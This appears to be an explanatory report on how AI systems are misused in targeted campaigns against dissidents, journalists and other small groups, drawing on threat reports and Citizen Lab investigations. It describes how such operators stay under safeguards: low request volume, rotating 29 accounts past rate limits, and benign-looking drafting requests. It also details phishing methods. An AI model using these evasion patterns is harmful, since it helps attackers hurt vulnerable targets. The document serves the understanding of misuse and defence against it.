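# Targeted, low-volume misuse of AI against individuals and small groups

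## How a targeted campaign differs from mass abuse

Targeted, low-volume misuse of AI is the sustained use of AI systems against a few people, or one small organisation, whom the attacker has chosen for who they are. The attacker may be a state that harasses, watches or coerces its critics abroad (transnational repression), or a private person pursuing a former partner. AI companies run safeguards against every kind of misuse, but a safeguard that can stop mass spam may not detect someone patiently targeting twelve people.

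A fictional exile newspaper has twelve staff and publishes abroad in the language of the country its editors fled. The government there wants to silence it, and an operator working for that government spends six months targeting the newspaper with an ordinary subscription to an AI service. The operator asks the AI to summarize the themes of a reporter's articles, then to translate a podcast in which the editor talks about family, and later to fix the tone of an email in which an invented doctoral student asks the reporter for an interview. On Fridays, the operator has the AI turn notes into a one-page report for a superior. Even on a busy day the operator makes only about ten requests, and a graduate student or a press office might make nearly all of the same ones.

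Real cases look much like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the maker of the AI model Claude, describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who used Claude to profile Uyghurs in Syria, draft approaches to possible informants in an Arabic dialect the operator did not speak, and format the results for a reporting chain. The operator also planned a campaign against journalists at the *Uyghur Post*.

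### Who attacks whom, and how to count the harm

Security specialists describe a danger with a threat model, which states who attacks whom, by what means and to what end. *Threat model*, a glossary entry by the digital-rights nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that nobody can guard against everything, so people have to decide which threats to take seriously. DW Akademie's *Threat modeling guide* for civil society groups turns this decision into four questions: what the group wants to protect, who its attackers are, whether they can succeed, and how likely they are to do so.

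In the newspaper's case, the attacker is a salaried person with time and a superior who expects results. The targets are twelve people and others nobody has listed. EFF (2025) points out that a threat to one person can also affect the people around them, which here means sources and relatives at home. The attacker uses an AI service, false identities and spear phishing (deceptive messages written for one recipient to obtain access or information). The aim is to learn who talks to the newspaper and to make its staff stop.

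Computer security long treated the targeted attacker as its standard case. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes this traditional model as one attacker trying everything against one defender, who therefore has to block everything. Herley argues that the model cannot hold for two billion internet users, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers and most people neglect most precautions without regularly coming to harm. That seems right for users as a whole, but the twelve journalists are in the minority for whom the old model still holds, so a safeguard tuned to the average user does not fit their situation.

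A company that protects everyone at once also needs a way to measure harm, and the common measures give more weight to harm that reaches more people. Reports on influence operations (covert attempts to sway opinion) often use the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation from one to six, with higher scores as its content spreads across platforms and communities. The campaign against the newspaper would score very low, since nobody outside the office needs to see any of the messages.

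OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes evidence of both a campaign's reach and its effect on the targets. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on operations against dissidents. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had drawn over 300 shares or comments, which is close to failure if judged by reach. Other reports claimed that dissidents had cut back their activity or given up entirely. OpenAI could not confirm everything the user wrote, and it found several of the targeted accounts still active, but it judged that these claims "should not be taken lightly". In a companion article, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, OpenAI wrote that anyone still measuring such operations by likes and retweets is missing the point.

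### The two kinds of misuse side by side

Mass abuse is misuse that reaches many people with much the same content or method, such as spam, common scams and bulk propaganda. A targeted campaign is a sustained effort against particular people or a small organisation, chosen for who they are. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of cybercrime, makes a similar distinction based on cost. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many users it reaches, while a targeted one takes effort for each user. AI may change that effort, so it is more useful to define a targeted campaign by how its victims are chosen, a definition that still applies if the effort falls to almost nothing.

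| | Mass abuse | Targeted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | Hundreds to millions | One person to a few dozen |
| Harm per victim | Often small, sometimes ruinous, as when a scam takes someone's savings | Often severe: exposure of sources, loss of safety, withdrawal from public life |
| Persistence | Usually moves on when a person does not respond | Returns to the same people for months under new pretexts |
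| Repetition of content | High: templates, batches, near-copies | Usually low: each message fits its recipient |
| Motive | Mostly money, or influence over a large audience | Control, silence, information, revenge |
| Who first notices | Often a platform or AI company, from the pattern | Often the target, or someone the target asks for help; sometimes nobody |

Mass abuse is repetitive, which makes it easier to detect. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, an early sign of coordination, and shared hosting let investigators trace them all to a single account. In Kenya, another operator requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Herley argues that an attack reaching millions can hardly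 go unnoticed, and that its spread alerts defenders and leads them to put more effort into stopping it.

Attackers in a targeted campaign may approach the same person repeatedly. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026), an investigation by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, reports that Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist exiled in Britain, received at least 13 phishing emails in one month. In June 2025, a supposed whistleblower sent the journalist Scilla Alecci a link that would have given the attackers access to her email account. She asked for another way to see the documents, but three weeks later he sent another such link, and in September a different "whistleblower" approached her. The investigation began partly because Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, became suspicious of a security alert in Chinese characters, which he does not read, and went to the Citizen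 Lab.

Motive matters because many defences work by making abuse unprofitable. In *SoK*, Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues review more than 150 research papers and news stories on online harassment. They argue that security and anti-abuse protections concentrate almost entirely on cybercrime and rely on the criminal's need for profit and many victims. If defenders block the point where a scam earns money, the spam and fake accounts that support it lose their purpose. Harassers act from ideology, disaffection or a wish for control, so there is no equivalent point to block. The researchers also distinguish abuse that the attacker wants the target to see from covert monitoring, which the target may never discover and so cannot report.

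The table describes tendencies, and real operations can combine traits from different columns. Herley notes that the advance-fee scam begins as bulk email and turns into manual manipulation of whoever answers. Brown and colleagues found repetition in a targeted campaign, where one invented researcher, "Amelia Chavez", had sent nearly identical emails to a Uyghur organisation and a Tibetan activist. Targeted campaigns do repeat themselves, sometimes carelessly, but the repetition shows up only when somebody compares the inboxes of several targets.

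### Little use of AI, or few victims

"Low-volume" combines two quantities that vary independently, platform volume (how much an operator uses an AI service) and the number of victims. According to Anthropic, a single Claude subscriber built a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. By contrast, OpenAI examined status reports claiming that more than 50 fake accounts had targeted one X user by posting hostile comments, sending terrorist images by direct message and filing false complaints. According to one report, the operation had 300 staff in a single province, though they had many other targets.

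Platform volume can also greatly understate the size of an operation. OpenAI saw one account, used largely for editing. According to the user's reports, the monitoring, profiling and translation behind it ran mainly on locally installed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. A targeted campaign is low-volume in the sense that it has few victims. It may send a platform ten requests a day, or an enormous number if the operator has automated agents working on the same twelve people around the clock.

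Targeted campaigns can affect many people in total, even though each has few victims. Thomas and colleagues surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries over three years. Of those surveyed, 7% reported stalking and 5% reported sustained bullying. The survey predates today's AI systems, so it cannot show how many stalkers use them. It does suggest that one person fixating on another is common.

### The layers of defence

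As a first layer, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for public information about the Chinese dissident Li Ying and for short comments insulting him. The models refused to write the personal attacks, but the newspaper's operator never asks for an insult.

A classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole account for likely misuse. It can block a request or refer the account to a human reviewer. A rate limit caps how much one account can use the service in a given period. This hinders an operator who needs thousands of headlines, although Anthropic reports that one such operator in Bangladesh got around the limits by rotating through 29 accounts. Someone who sends only ten requests a day will not reach the limit.

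Trust and safety is the staff and procedures a company uses to enforce its rules on users. Its reviewers look at flagged accounts and decide whether to warn, restrict or ban them. Their review budget, the number of cases they can examine in a given time, limits how many suspicions the company can act on.

Threat intelligence teams follow particular actors across accounts and platforms instead of judging single messages. They rely heavily on account linking, which means establishing that several accounts or sessions belong to one operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company as focusing on patterns of behaviour more than on isolated exchanges with a model. Such a team could in principle connect the summary, the podcast, the doctoral student and the Friday report, but it would first need a reason to look.

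Four terms describe how well a safeguard performs. The base rate is the share of all accounts or conversations that are misuse of a given kind. The detection rate is the share of real misuse that the safeguard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent use that it flags. Herley quotes figures for both rates in mammograms, which catch about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. It also depends on the base rate, so calculating it for mammograms would require knowing what share of the women screened have cancer. The lower the precision, the more of their day reviewers spend on flagged accounts whose owners did nothing wrong.

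### What "systematically missed" means

"Systematically missed" means that safeguards miss targeted campaigns more often than equally severe mass abuse because of how companies designed those safeguards. One undetected campaign is little evidence of this, since every safeguard misses something.

The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of abuse are equally severe, since a company may reasonably spend more effort on abuse that does more harm in total. Severity is hard to compare, because someone has to weigh a reporter driven out of journalism against several hundred people who each lost a month's wages, and a measure of reach like the Breakout Scale cannot do that. The condition about design excludes cases where the operator escapes through exceptional skill or through luck, such as a reviewer misreading one file. It applies when the operator escapes because every automatic check looks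 for volume, repetition or openly hostile requests, and the campaign has none of these.

Undetected campaigns are even harder to count. Companies publish cases they caught, and Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel activity it has found, as opposed to typical misuse. The campaigns that companies miss become known through targets, courts or leaks, if at all.

Safeguards may miss targeted campaigns because of how they are designed. Thomas and colleagues made nearly the same argument about security and anti-abuse protections generally, but it may not apply to AI services, whose operators can see an attack while someone is still drafting it. If it does apply, these campaigns should tend to be discovered late and by people outside the company.

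Investigators who track particular actors may catch the misuse that automatic checks miss. Anthropic, for example, found and banned the operator who was profiling Uyghurs. But one success doesn't show how often investigators catch such operators, or how long the targets had to wait for the ban.

The gap may also exist but hardly matter, because AI adds too little to these campaigns. ChatGPT refused when the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about the newspaper, though, because the operation had hundreds of staff and other AI models, its target was a national politician, and the posts that OpenAI could find drew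 almost no audience. A lone operator who cannot read the newspaper's language may depend on AI far more.

Each of these answers can be partly right. A classifier could allow every request the operator makes, and an investigator could still find the account in the fourth month because one of the twelve staff had reported the doctoral student's email. Whether the safeguards worked would then depend on what happened to the newspaper and its sources in the first three months.

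## What investigators working with the targets have found

A reporter at the exile newspaper who receives the invented doctoral student's email can pass it to an outside investigator. The investigator can read the message, compare it with what other people received and ask how it affected the reporter, but usually has to infer how the attacker wrote it. An AI company, by contrast, sees the drafting but rarely learns what happened to the draft. Much of the public evidence from targets' inboxes comes from the Citizen Lab and the organisations that bring it their suspicious mail.

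### Ten organisations and 817 emails

*Targeted Threat Index* (Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2014) studied 817 suspicious emails received by ten civil society organisations. The collection ran from October 2009 to December 2013. Eight of the organisations worked on China or Tibet and had 20 staff or fewer, and the other two were large human rights groups. Staff forwarded emails they found suspicious, and two organisations also provided old archives.

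Existing severity scores rated software flaws and ignored how convincing the accompanying message was. The researchers therefore built an index that multiplies two numbers:

TTI score = social engineering base value × technical sophistication multiplier

Social engineering means manipulating a person into giving access. The base value is a rating of how well the email fits its recipient.

| Base value | What the email is like |
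|---|---|
| 0 | Spam or general phishing, however harmful |
| 1 | Aimed at a particular recipient, but irrelevant or obviously false |
| 2 | Relevant, but with flaws that make it look questionable |
| 3 | Relevant, consistent with public information, and in the name of a real person or organisation |
| 4 | As for 3, and also addresses the recipient or the organisation by name |
| 5 | Also draws on confidential information, such as the minutes of an internal meeting |

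The multiplier runs from 1 to 2 and measures how well the malware hides itself and resists analysis. Untargeted attacks score 0 regardless of the malware they carry.

The researchers scored one email, sent to activists in Bahrain, that carried FinFisher, a commercial spyware product. It used a real journalist's name, but the text was badly tailored and looked questionable, so its base value was 2. The spyware embedded itself in the operating system, scrambled its own code with a custom tool and used at least half a dozen techniques to hinder analysis. It therefore received the maximum multiplier, also 2, which gave the email a score of 4 (2 × 2). The highest score in the main collection was 6.25. One of the emails with that score had a base value of 5 and carried a version of Gh0st RAT, an old and fairly simple remote-control program with a multiplier of 1.25.

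That ranking is partly due to the formula, in which a better message can raise a score fivefold and better malware can only double it. But the pattern also holds when the two numbers are taken separately. More than half the emails to the three Tibetan groups with large samples had a base value of 3 or higher, while most of the malware rated 1 or 1.25 and none rated above 1.5. Nearly all the emails to Tibetan groups (97%) mentioned issues in the region, and 52% impersonated real organisations. An email to one of the China groups claimed to come from its funder and mentioned a meeting that the two had scheduled but not announced, so the attackers had probably already broken into somebody's email.

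So the attackers put their effort into learning about people and writing to them, which a language model can now do. The messages can also look entirely innocent. One email with a base value of 3 was written as a polite note from a consultant at a Tibetan career centre about an attached activity report, with contact details that anyone could verify online. The forged sender address and the infected attachment showed that it was an attack, and a company whose AI had drafted the note would have seen neither.

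One campaign sent the same malware to three of the organisations, disguised differently for each: as a message from a personal friend, a story about an apartment fire, and a video of a speech by the Dalai Lama. The researchers could link the emails because they were able to examine the malware from all three. Five people rated the messages using a code book and background from the organisations. Hardy and colleagues thought software could not do this rating because it requires close familiarity with the subject. Language models have weakened that objection since 2014, but a model would still need to be given background such as the fact that the meeting with the funder was secret.

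### What security companies choose to publish

Scholars and officials learn much of what they know about hacking from the public reports of commercial security firms. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from firms and 71 from independent research centres. They coded each report for whether it discussed an attack on civil society and how prominently. Of the firms' reports, 82 (13%) mentioned civil society. It was the main subject of 22 (4%) and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it only in passing.

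Attacks on civil society might really be 13% of the total or less, so a low share does not by itself prove neglect. The evidence is better where the researchers followed a single attacker. In 2016, APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, ran a phishing campaign. According to SecureWorks, a commercial firm, 36% of the targets were activists, journalists and other members of civil society, second only to the military at 41%. Yet of the 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. In another case, Trend Micro described a group that attacked governments and industry. The company listed a domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical evidence but did not discuss Tibetans.

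Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to firms' commercial incentives. Firms publish free reports to advertise their private reports and protection services, so they favour ingenious attacks, well-known attackers and victims who resemble possible customers. A small exile group has no money to spend on these services, and attackers can usually reach it with cheap, familiar methods. The Citizen Lab estimated that one phishing operation against Tibetan activists cost about $1,000. No firm reported on it at the time, and the first commercial report on that attacker appeared only after its methods had improved.

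The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. The sample also stops in 2018, and Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, which competes with the firms for attention. Still, the APT28 comparison is difficult to explain away, because the firms had evidence that civil society was a major target and mostly left it out.

### The two groups in *Tall Tales*

Brown and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of such campaigns. They tracked two groups, which they named GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP ("Carp" is the Citizen Lab's label for attackers linked to China). GLITTER CARP targeted Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists as well as journalists, sometimes including people with only distant ties to those communities. It mostly sought passwords, which it collected through fake Google login pages.

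Before a security alert led Mehmet Tohti to the Citizen Lab, someone he took for a well-known Uyghur film director wrote to him on WhatsApp and asked for his email address. An email then invited him to preview a documentary. He confirmed that the film company existed and clicked the link, but closed the page when it asked for his Google password. An employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project also tried to verify a contact, asking a supposed reporter on Signal to write by email. The attackers sent the email, then sent the malicious link on Signal.

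That supposed reporter claimed to work for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which had published an investigation of China's pursuit of its critics abroad in April 2025. GLITTER CARP used ICIJ's name repeatedly and copied ICIJ's web pages, changing only the contact address. Many of its emails contained an invisible image that let the attackers see when the recipient opened the message. The sites hosting those images displayed a Spanish cocktail recipe copied from a real blog.

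ICIJ interviewed Kuochun Hung of the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, one of the people whom impostors had approached in ICIJ's name. In May 2025, he received an interview request from someone posing as the financial journalist Yi-Shan Chen. The questions seemed too basic for a senior reporter, so he played along without clicking anything. The impostor gave up, returned a few weeks later with questions about religious organisations, and in December offered to send him a new Samsung phone, which never arrived. Almost all the messages came during office hours. At least five people in Taiwan received messages from the same fake Chen.

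SEQUIN CARP concentrated on journalists and developed its characters more fully. It based the most developed one on a real news story. In early June 2025, the Chinese outlet Caixin reported that a Beijing court assistant had fled to Japan after allegedly stealing up to 300 million yuan. An X account in his name then appeared, protesting his innocence. Three days later, the attackers emailed Scilla Alecci, an ICIJ journalist, posing as him, the first of two supposed whistleblowers they used to approach her. Brown and colleagues think the attackers probably ran the X account too, so that a journalist who checked the story would find support for it. The attackers' link led to a genuine Google page that asked Alecci to let an outside application read, send and delete her mail. Anyone who agrees gives the attacker access that can continue after a password change, and two-factor authentication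 does not stop it.

Both groups made careless mistakes. In the first email to Alecci, the sender's name, the address and the signature did not match, and the sender's name changed later in the conversation. GLITTER CARP registered a domain resembling ICIJ's name to send email, but the website at that domain announced the coming launch of an "International Organization for Children and Youth". Brown and colleagues take such errors as a sign that the operations put speed and quantity ahead of precision. The attackers chose people for who they were, but tailored their approaches less carefully than the word "targeted" suggests.

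The investigation began with a few people who came forward. Tohti's emails led the researchers to more than a hundred domains, and partner organisations supplied further messages that used the same servers. The format of the link in Alecci's email led them, through a database of malware samples, to a defence reporter in the United States whom SEQUIN CARP had apparently also approached. Linking accounts in this way, using evidence from recipients, depends on those recipients keeping their emails and agreeing to share them.

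### Who was paid, and how much

Brown and colleagues conclude with high confidence that both groups are affiliated with the Chinese government, and with medium confidence that private contractors did the work. GLITTER CARP's servers also appeared in attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which looks like the work of one company with several contracts. SEQUIN CARP kept using the same kind of link even after Alecci had resisted it, which suggests a small budget.

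The investigators take prices for this market from documents leaked from I-Soon, another Chinese hacking contractor. I-Soon priced collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000. Neither figure is the price of pursuing an activist, and nothing ties I-Soon to the two campaigns. But the figures show that a government could buy this sort of work cheaply, and an individual's email account should cost less than a ministry's data.

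Taiwanese authorities later alleged that a local company had collected accounts on the messaging app LINE, registered to Taiwanese phone numbers, and rented them to a firm in Xiamen, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Operators then used the accounts to pose as international journalists, including ICIJ's. Prosecutors issued deferred prosecution orders against two executives. The authorities said the operation had been running since 2023 and had caused no major data leaks, according to TaiwanPlus' *Two Taiwanese Charged for Aiding Chinese Espionage Ring*.

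### Whether the attackers used AI

The only hint of AI use in *Tall Tales* is an email from the invented researcher "Amelia Chavez" that contained three different names, which Brown and colleagues call a possible sign of AI hallucination. A hurried person reusing a template could make the same mistake. Otherwise, they treat AI-assisted targeting as a danger that could make attacks more numerous and sophisticated.

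ICIJ reports a better clue, a link from the false Chen to Hung that ended in a tag naming ChatGPT as its source. The sender had probably copied it from a ChatGPT answer. The link led to an American newspaper correspondent's biography, which suggests that the operator used ChatGPT to look people up, but it does not show who or what wrote the messages. Alecci also thought that some of the false whistleblower's phrases sounded like AI, but style is weak evidence, especially in the formal English of someone who may be writing in a second language.

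The firmest evidence of AI use comes from OpenAI. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the banning of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with two groups already known to the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. Someone had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Volexity had seen phishing from the same "Amelia Chavez" address that was used to email the Uyghur and Tibetan organisations, and Proofpoint had seen a nearly identical address. Whoever sent those emails therefore probably used ChatGPT, though not necessarily for those particular messages. It is less clear whether the sender was GLITTER CARP, because Brown and colleagues attribute the malware in the Chavez emails to a separate group in one passage but treat Volexity's attacker as GLITTER CARP in another. There is no comparable evidence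 for SEQUIN CARP.

The operators in OpenAI's account asked for short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, written as if from academics or conference organisers, then adjusted the tone or swapped in regional terms. They also asked for help with malware. OpenAI judged that they gained speed and fluency and that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". The second judgement concerns only technical capability, but Hardy and colleagues had found that attackers on civil society relied mainly on the quality of the message, so a more fluent email may matter more to a Tibetan group than a new exploit.

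The same case suggests how neglect by security firms could also limit what AI companies detect. OpenAI could compare these accounts with public reports, including Proofpoint's on attacks against the semiconductor industry. If a contractor emailed only exiles, there might be no published malware or email address to compare with. OpenAI does not say how it first found the accounts, so this weakness is plausible but unconfirmed. The World Uyghur Congress received its "Chavez" email in about July 2025, and OpenAI published its account of the bans on 1 October.

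### Cases that look different

Some attackers are harder to notice than those in *Tall Tales*. In December 2026, the Citizen Lab's *Protopterus* described custom Windows malware used against an Azerbaijani think tank and the spouses of political prisoners. It could steal files and record keystrokes, and the newest version could record sound from applications. Most anti-virus programs missed the two samples, which dated from 2024 and 2026. The campaign had gone unnoticed until several people shared the malware with Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a security helpline, which passed it to the Citizen Lab in May 2026. This attacker did invest in technology, and chose very few victims. The investigators think the attacker was most likely part of the Azerbaijani government or working for it.

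Access Now also investigated phishing attacks in 2023 and 2024 on two prominent critics of the Egyptian government, the journalist Mostafa Al-A'sar and the politician Ahmed Eltantawy. Al-A'sar had already entered his Apple password when a login alert from a distant place in Egypt made him stop and ask for help. Neither attack succeeded, but a similar one in 2025, possibly by the same group, gained access to a Lebanese journalist's Apple account. The security company Lookout concluded that unknown clients had hired hackers with ties to Asia. Forensic investigators could not say with confidence who had ordered the attacks, and an AI company that found such hackers among its users might learn no more about the client than they did.

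Sometimes a technology company notices an attack first. Citizen Lab researchers describe how an attacker posing as a US State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military, to create and hand over special passwords for his email accounts. Google spotted and blocked the attack. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that Apple warned a Serbian man that someone had targeted him with spyware. He had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. Google and Apple can see a strange login or an attempted infection because they run the accounts and devices under attack, but a company that only supplied the wording of an email can't.

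### What the campaigns do to people

A failed attack can still do harm. Tohti never gave up his password, but he describes in The Record's *China-linked hackers led phishing campaigns targeting journalists and activists, researchers say* how he replaced his devices and has them checked every month for signs of intrusion. Other advocates have pulled back from working with his organisation for fear of becoming targets themselves. "Automatic censorship and automatic fear comes with it," he said. Their withdrawal would partly achieve the aim of an attacker who wanted to isolate him.

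The attacks also harm the people being impersonated. The real Yi-Shan Chen complained to ICIJ that the impostors were using the credibility of investigative reporters to collect intelligence. False interview requests give activists more reason to ignore real ones. Brown and colleagues argue that impersonation erodes the trust activists and reporters depend on, and that constantly checking messages takes time and money away from their work.

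When attackers do get in, they can use what they find to discredit or blackmail people. In other research on Azerbaijani dissidents, Citizen Lab describes an exiled journalist who had reported on corruption in the oil and gas industry. A programme broadcast recordings of her private conversations with a colleague and portrayed her as a traitor, and someone threatened to publish private pictures of her unless she stopped working. Blackmailers threatened another critic with intimate footage from his sister's bedroom. Such material can strain a family and silence people who were never politically active.

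The gravest case in this literature concerns Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada with a popular satirical channel. As Maschmeyer and colleagues recount, the Citizen Lab reported on 1 October 2018 that spyware had infected his phone. The journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul the next day. The two men had been planning an online opposition campaign over WhatsApp, and Saudi intelligence had been monitoring their conversation through Abdulaziz's phone. It is not known whether the surveillance influenced the decision to kill Khashoggi.

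Broader figures are scarce. ICIJ and its partners interviewed more than 100 targets of Chinese repression, and about half had experienced online smears, hacking attempts or phishing. One of them, the Paris-based artist Jiang Shengda, now receives two to four phishing emails a day. Chinese security officials have also repeatedly questioned his family in Beijing, and Tohti receives threatening calls from police in China. The interviews show that people change their behaviour, but because they face several kinds of pressure at once, nobody can say how much of their fear comes from the emails, let alone from any AI that helped to write them.

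### Who asks for help

Nearly all of this evidence begins with someone noticing something suspicious, and the people who did were unusually vigilant. Tohti distrusted a security alert, Hung's outlet monitors information manipulation, and Alecci had coordinated the ICIJ investigation of Chinese repression. A volunteer who clicked on a link, saw nothing odd and carried on would not appear in any of these studies.

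Hardy and colleagues recognized this problem in their own collection and called their count a lower bound. The best attacks are the least likely to arouse suspicion, and the researchers could not tell from the forwarded emails whether an attack had succeeded on somebody else's computer. One Tibetan group submitted 365 emails and another submitted two, which may reflect reporting habits and how early each group joined as well as the number of attacks. The finding that attackers use simple malware has the same weakness, since people can report only what they catch, and *Protopterus* is an example of what they may overlook for two years.

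Brown and colleagues also found signs of targets they did not identify. They found two web addresses that imitated the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper linked to the Falun Gong spiritual movement, but no one from Falun Gong who had received an attack. Published totals differ even for the people they did identify. They report dozens of targets in civil society, while ICIJ reports at least a dozen. No one can calculate a rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many activists and journalists received nothing, or received something and deleted it.

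Which cases investigators see also depends on where targets are and what work they do. Hardy's team recruited partly through existing contacts, which helps to explain why eight of its ten organisations worked on China or Tibet. Maschmeyer and colleagues examined requests to Access Now's helpline between January 2016 and May 2018 and found attacks spread much more widely around the world than in the commercial reports. But the helpline is for activists, journalists and other members of civil society, so someone whose former partner is using AI to pursue them falls outside that group and is more likely to go to the police.

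## Why targeting used to be expensive, and what AI changes

Tibetan groups and exiled journalists regularly receive deceptive emails that someone has researched and written specifically for them. Most people never receive one, although many of them would be easier to fool. In several papers, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, attributed this largely to the cost of human effort. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reduce that cost.

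### The price of one more victim

Herley puts the difference between scalable and targeted attacks into a formula. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Once a criminal has the infrastructure, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a Threatpost news report on Herley's work. The cost of a targeted attack, however, rises in proportion to the number of people attacked.

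*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares targeted attacks with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammers only broke even, a targeted attacker with the same budget could spend an hour of minimum-wage labour on each of 386 people. The targeted attacker therefore has to make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people.

A better success rate can't close that gap. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing fooled 16% of recipients and personalised phishing fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so almost nobody is worth the attacker's time. The spammers couldn't profitably have added personal details to their emails either, because even a 4.5-fold improvement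 would have justified spending only about $0.00002 more on each message.

### Why most people were not worth finding

A criminal who wants money has to satisfy a simple condition:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Finding victims is harder than it sounds. Suppose that in a population of N people, a share d are viable, meaning that an attack on them would succeed and pay. The attacker can't see who they are and has to go by signs such as occupation or address. Let tp be the share of viable people whom the attacker picks out, and fp the share of everyone else whom the attacker picks by mistake. The attacker then makes d × tp × N successful attacks and (1 − d) × fp × N wasted ones. If at least a share T of all attacks must succeed, then

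d × tp / (d × tp + (1 − d) × fp) ≥ T

When d and T are both small, this is approximately

tp / fp ≥ T / d

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. T/d is then 1/20 divided by 1/10,000, or 500, so the attacker needs a sign that is 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. A sign shared by half of them and by one in 1,000 of the others would pick out 50 viable victims and about 1,000 other people, which is close to the one in 20 the attacker needs. For comparison, Herley cites mammograms, where a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among people without it.

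The problem gets worse as victims become rarer. In one example from *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), when the share of people who are viable targets drops from one in 10 to one in 100, the most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims. The attacker also needs a good supply of past victims to learn which signs to look for. And if each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success, however large the prize.

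The answer to the paper's title question is similar. Every reply takes up the scammer's time, and an absurd story about West African millions puts off sceptical people who would waste it.

The expense of targeting protected people who took few precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose account can be accessed by anyone who knows their dog's name. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost a criminal far more than the information is worth.

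### The attacks defenders could afford to ignore

Targeted attacks are less likely than mass attacks to alert defenders. If only one journalist receives a message, there may be no second copy for a spam filter to match and no other recipient to complain.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the magazine version of his argument, Herley concludes that defenders can't stop everything, so they should rank attacks by probable harm to the whole population and look among the non-scalable ones for attacks to neglect. That is sensible advice for protecting bank customers. But if an AI company applied it to every kind of misuse, the campaign against the exile newspaper would be among the first cases it neglected.

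The ranking also depends on what an attacker can sell. Herley lists email messages and social media accounts among the low-value assets because criminals struggle to make money from them. For the newspaper, though, the editor's inbox may be its most valuable asset, because it contains the names of sources. Herley discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent hours getting into accounts and then wiped several devices. An attacker seeking profit would have gained little from this, but Honan still lost the data.

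### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits the theory to crime for money and leaves open who is most at risk from other attackers. The government pursuing the newspaper already has twelve names and wants to reach all of them, so it doesn't have to search a population for promising victims, and d is effectively 1. A former partner has an even easier start, because they probably already know personal details such as the name of the target's dog.

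The profit condition doesn't restrain these attackers either, because they aren't trying to earn money. But their time is limited, and they may lack skills or languages. As an invented example, suppose one approach to a reporter takes an operator ten hours: six to read and translate the reporter's work, two to write the messages and two to keep up the conversation. If AI reduces the reading, translating and writing to one hour, each approach takes three hours, and the operator can make 13 approaches in a 40-hour week instead of four. The operator could also keep to four and prepare each one much better. Conversation then takes up most of the time spent on each of the three-hour approaches, until the operator automates that as well.

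How much AI helps an attacker depends on what they could already afford. Chinese contractors' prices suggest that a state could buy the labour for targeting cheaply before AI. A stalker usually can't hire a translator and a researcher, so a subscription that replaces both may make a bigger difference. The same applies to surveillance. Carlini (2025) points out in *Are large language models worth it?* that tracking one person around a city used to take at least a few people, which limited how many targets anyone could follow.

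### Reach and tailoring at the same time

Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, argues with Nasr and other colleagues in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that attackers seeking money have always had to choose between doing something generic to millions of people and something elaborate to a few. Ransomware is a generic attack that locks everyone's files and demands payment, but many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to keep secret. Finding it used to require a person to read through the files. A language model can read everything and adapt the attack to each victim.

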